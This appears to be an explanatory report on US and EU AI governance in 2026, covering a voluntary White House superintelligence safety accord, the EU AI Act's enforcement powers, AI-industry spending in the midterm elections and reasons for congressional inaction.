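On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems
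- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord does not legally bind the companies, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. If a company chooses both, it can pass almost any audit. The accord may still be useful if a future Congress copies it into law, a possibility the text mentions, because the companies would find it hard to argue that rules they had signed were unworkable.

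Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to. None of the accord's four layers would slow a company down unless its own board decided to hold a model back. Amodei, standing with the president, said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

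### Europe's rules

The European Commission could act without a new accord because the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market.

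The EU's AI Act goes a good deal further than the White House accord, but it is far from a halt. It mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, so a company could train a far stronger one in Texas and keep it off the European market. The European Commission has also worried about Europe falling behind. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by more than a year.

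### Money in the midterms

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. Public First, which is unrelated to the London polling firm of that name, wants more oversight. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it in 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

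| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Of the candidates Leading the Future supported, 85% won, compared with 59% for the other network. But Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the difference is weak evidence of influence. Neither network was asking for a ban on superintelligence. One was backed by a company that is building powerful AI and wants rules, and the other by investors and an executive who want fewer rules.

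Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over the June primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. The industry could claim a victory and a warning to other legislators, but it is not clear that the $8 million beat him. He had not been close to the front of a crowded field when the attacks began, and Weigel thought at the time that they were helping him.

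The networks mostly withdrew in the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by *The Intercept* that found they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. South Carolina was an exception. Committees allied with the industry spent $4.8 million there backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News). Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

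### Whether AI decided any races

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Democrats who campaigned on unease about data centres and won, including Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who took back a Senate seat in Ohio. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a House seat after making his work on state AI law central to his campaign.

However, Democrats won almost everywhere that night, including places where they had not been competitive for years. Suppose the national mood alone was enough for 80% of Democrats in close races to win. Then four out of five who attacked data centres would have won even if no voter cared about the subject. Measuring the effect of AI would require comparing these candidates with Democrats in similar districts who talked about something else, which is impossible from a list of winners alone. Similarly, Graham lost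 despite the industry's money, but this does not show that the money caused the defeat.

Contests within one party are more informative because the national mood cannot explain their results. In Los Angeles, a group called Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat, who beat him. But Gomez had nearly lost to another Democrat in 2022, so he was vulnerable before any AI money was spent. Many of the advertisements did not mention AI, so voters they persuaded were not voting about AI. One of Leading the Future's first, for a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and otherwise mentioned only technology investment and China.

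Two thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites another figure, that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This cannot be compared directly with the 6% who had named AI as a top issue in early summer, because the earlier poll allowed only two top issues and the later question combined extinction, jobs and electricity bills in one answer. Some of the rise is probably real, given the events of September, but the exit polls cannot show how much, or how many of those voters were thinking about superintelligence.

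### Why there is so little law

The simplest explanation for why the Sanders–Casar bill did not pass is lack of time. Its text was released only 41 days before the election, and members of Congress spent many of those days campaigning. But lack of time does not explain Congress's inaction over the previous three years, when polls already showed that most Americans wanted AI slowed down. Congress can also act quickly when it wants to, as it did in March 2020, when it passed a $2 trillion relief law within weeks of the pandemic's arrival.

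Low salience explains those years better. A legislator who ignored AI in 2024 lost few votes, because hardly anyone chose a candidate on that issue. It is a weaker explanation after September 2026, when the House leadership felt enough pressure to schedule a vote on data centres and electricity bills. Their choice of topic shows which public worries they thought voters would punish them for ignoring.

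Lobbying surely matters, though it works better for blocking laws than for passing them. For years the industry has wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate rejected one such attempt by 99 votes to 1. Several states have regulated the same companies over their objections. California and New York now require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law suggests that money alone cannot prevent regulation, since most of the leading companies are based there and employ thousands of people.

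The states are a useful comparison because their governors do not run foreign policy. Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, give rivalry with China as their reason for refusing, and Johnson said in September that a moratorium would let China overtake America. This is a serious argument against a unilateral halt, but a poor one against requiring the outside audits that the companies accepted at the White House, which would take them little time. So fear of China can explain why there is no ban, but not why there are no milder rules. Milder rules are missing more directly because the president and the leaders of Congress preferred voluntary promises. Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to understand the technology.

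Congress also passed no such rules in 2023 and 2024, when a Democrat was president and his party held the Senate, so party control doesn't fully explain their absence. The issue's low priority and the ease of blocking a bill seem to have been enough to stop them then. Democrats will control the House from January, and Casar wants AI to be a priority. Trump can veto any bill they get through the Senate, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, so a federal law before 2029 will probably need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans. The skinny bill will be an early test of whether that many Republicans would support one.
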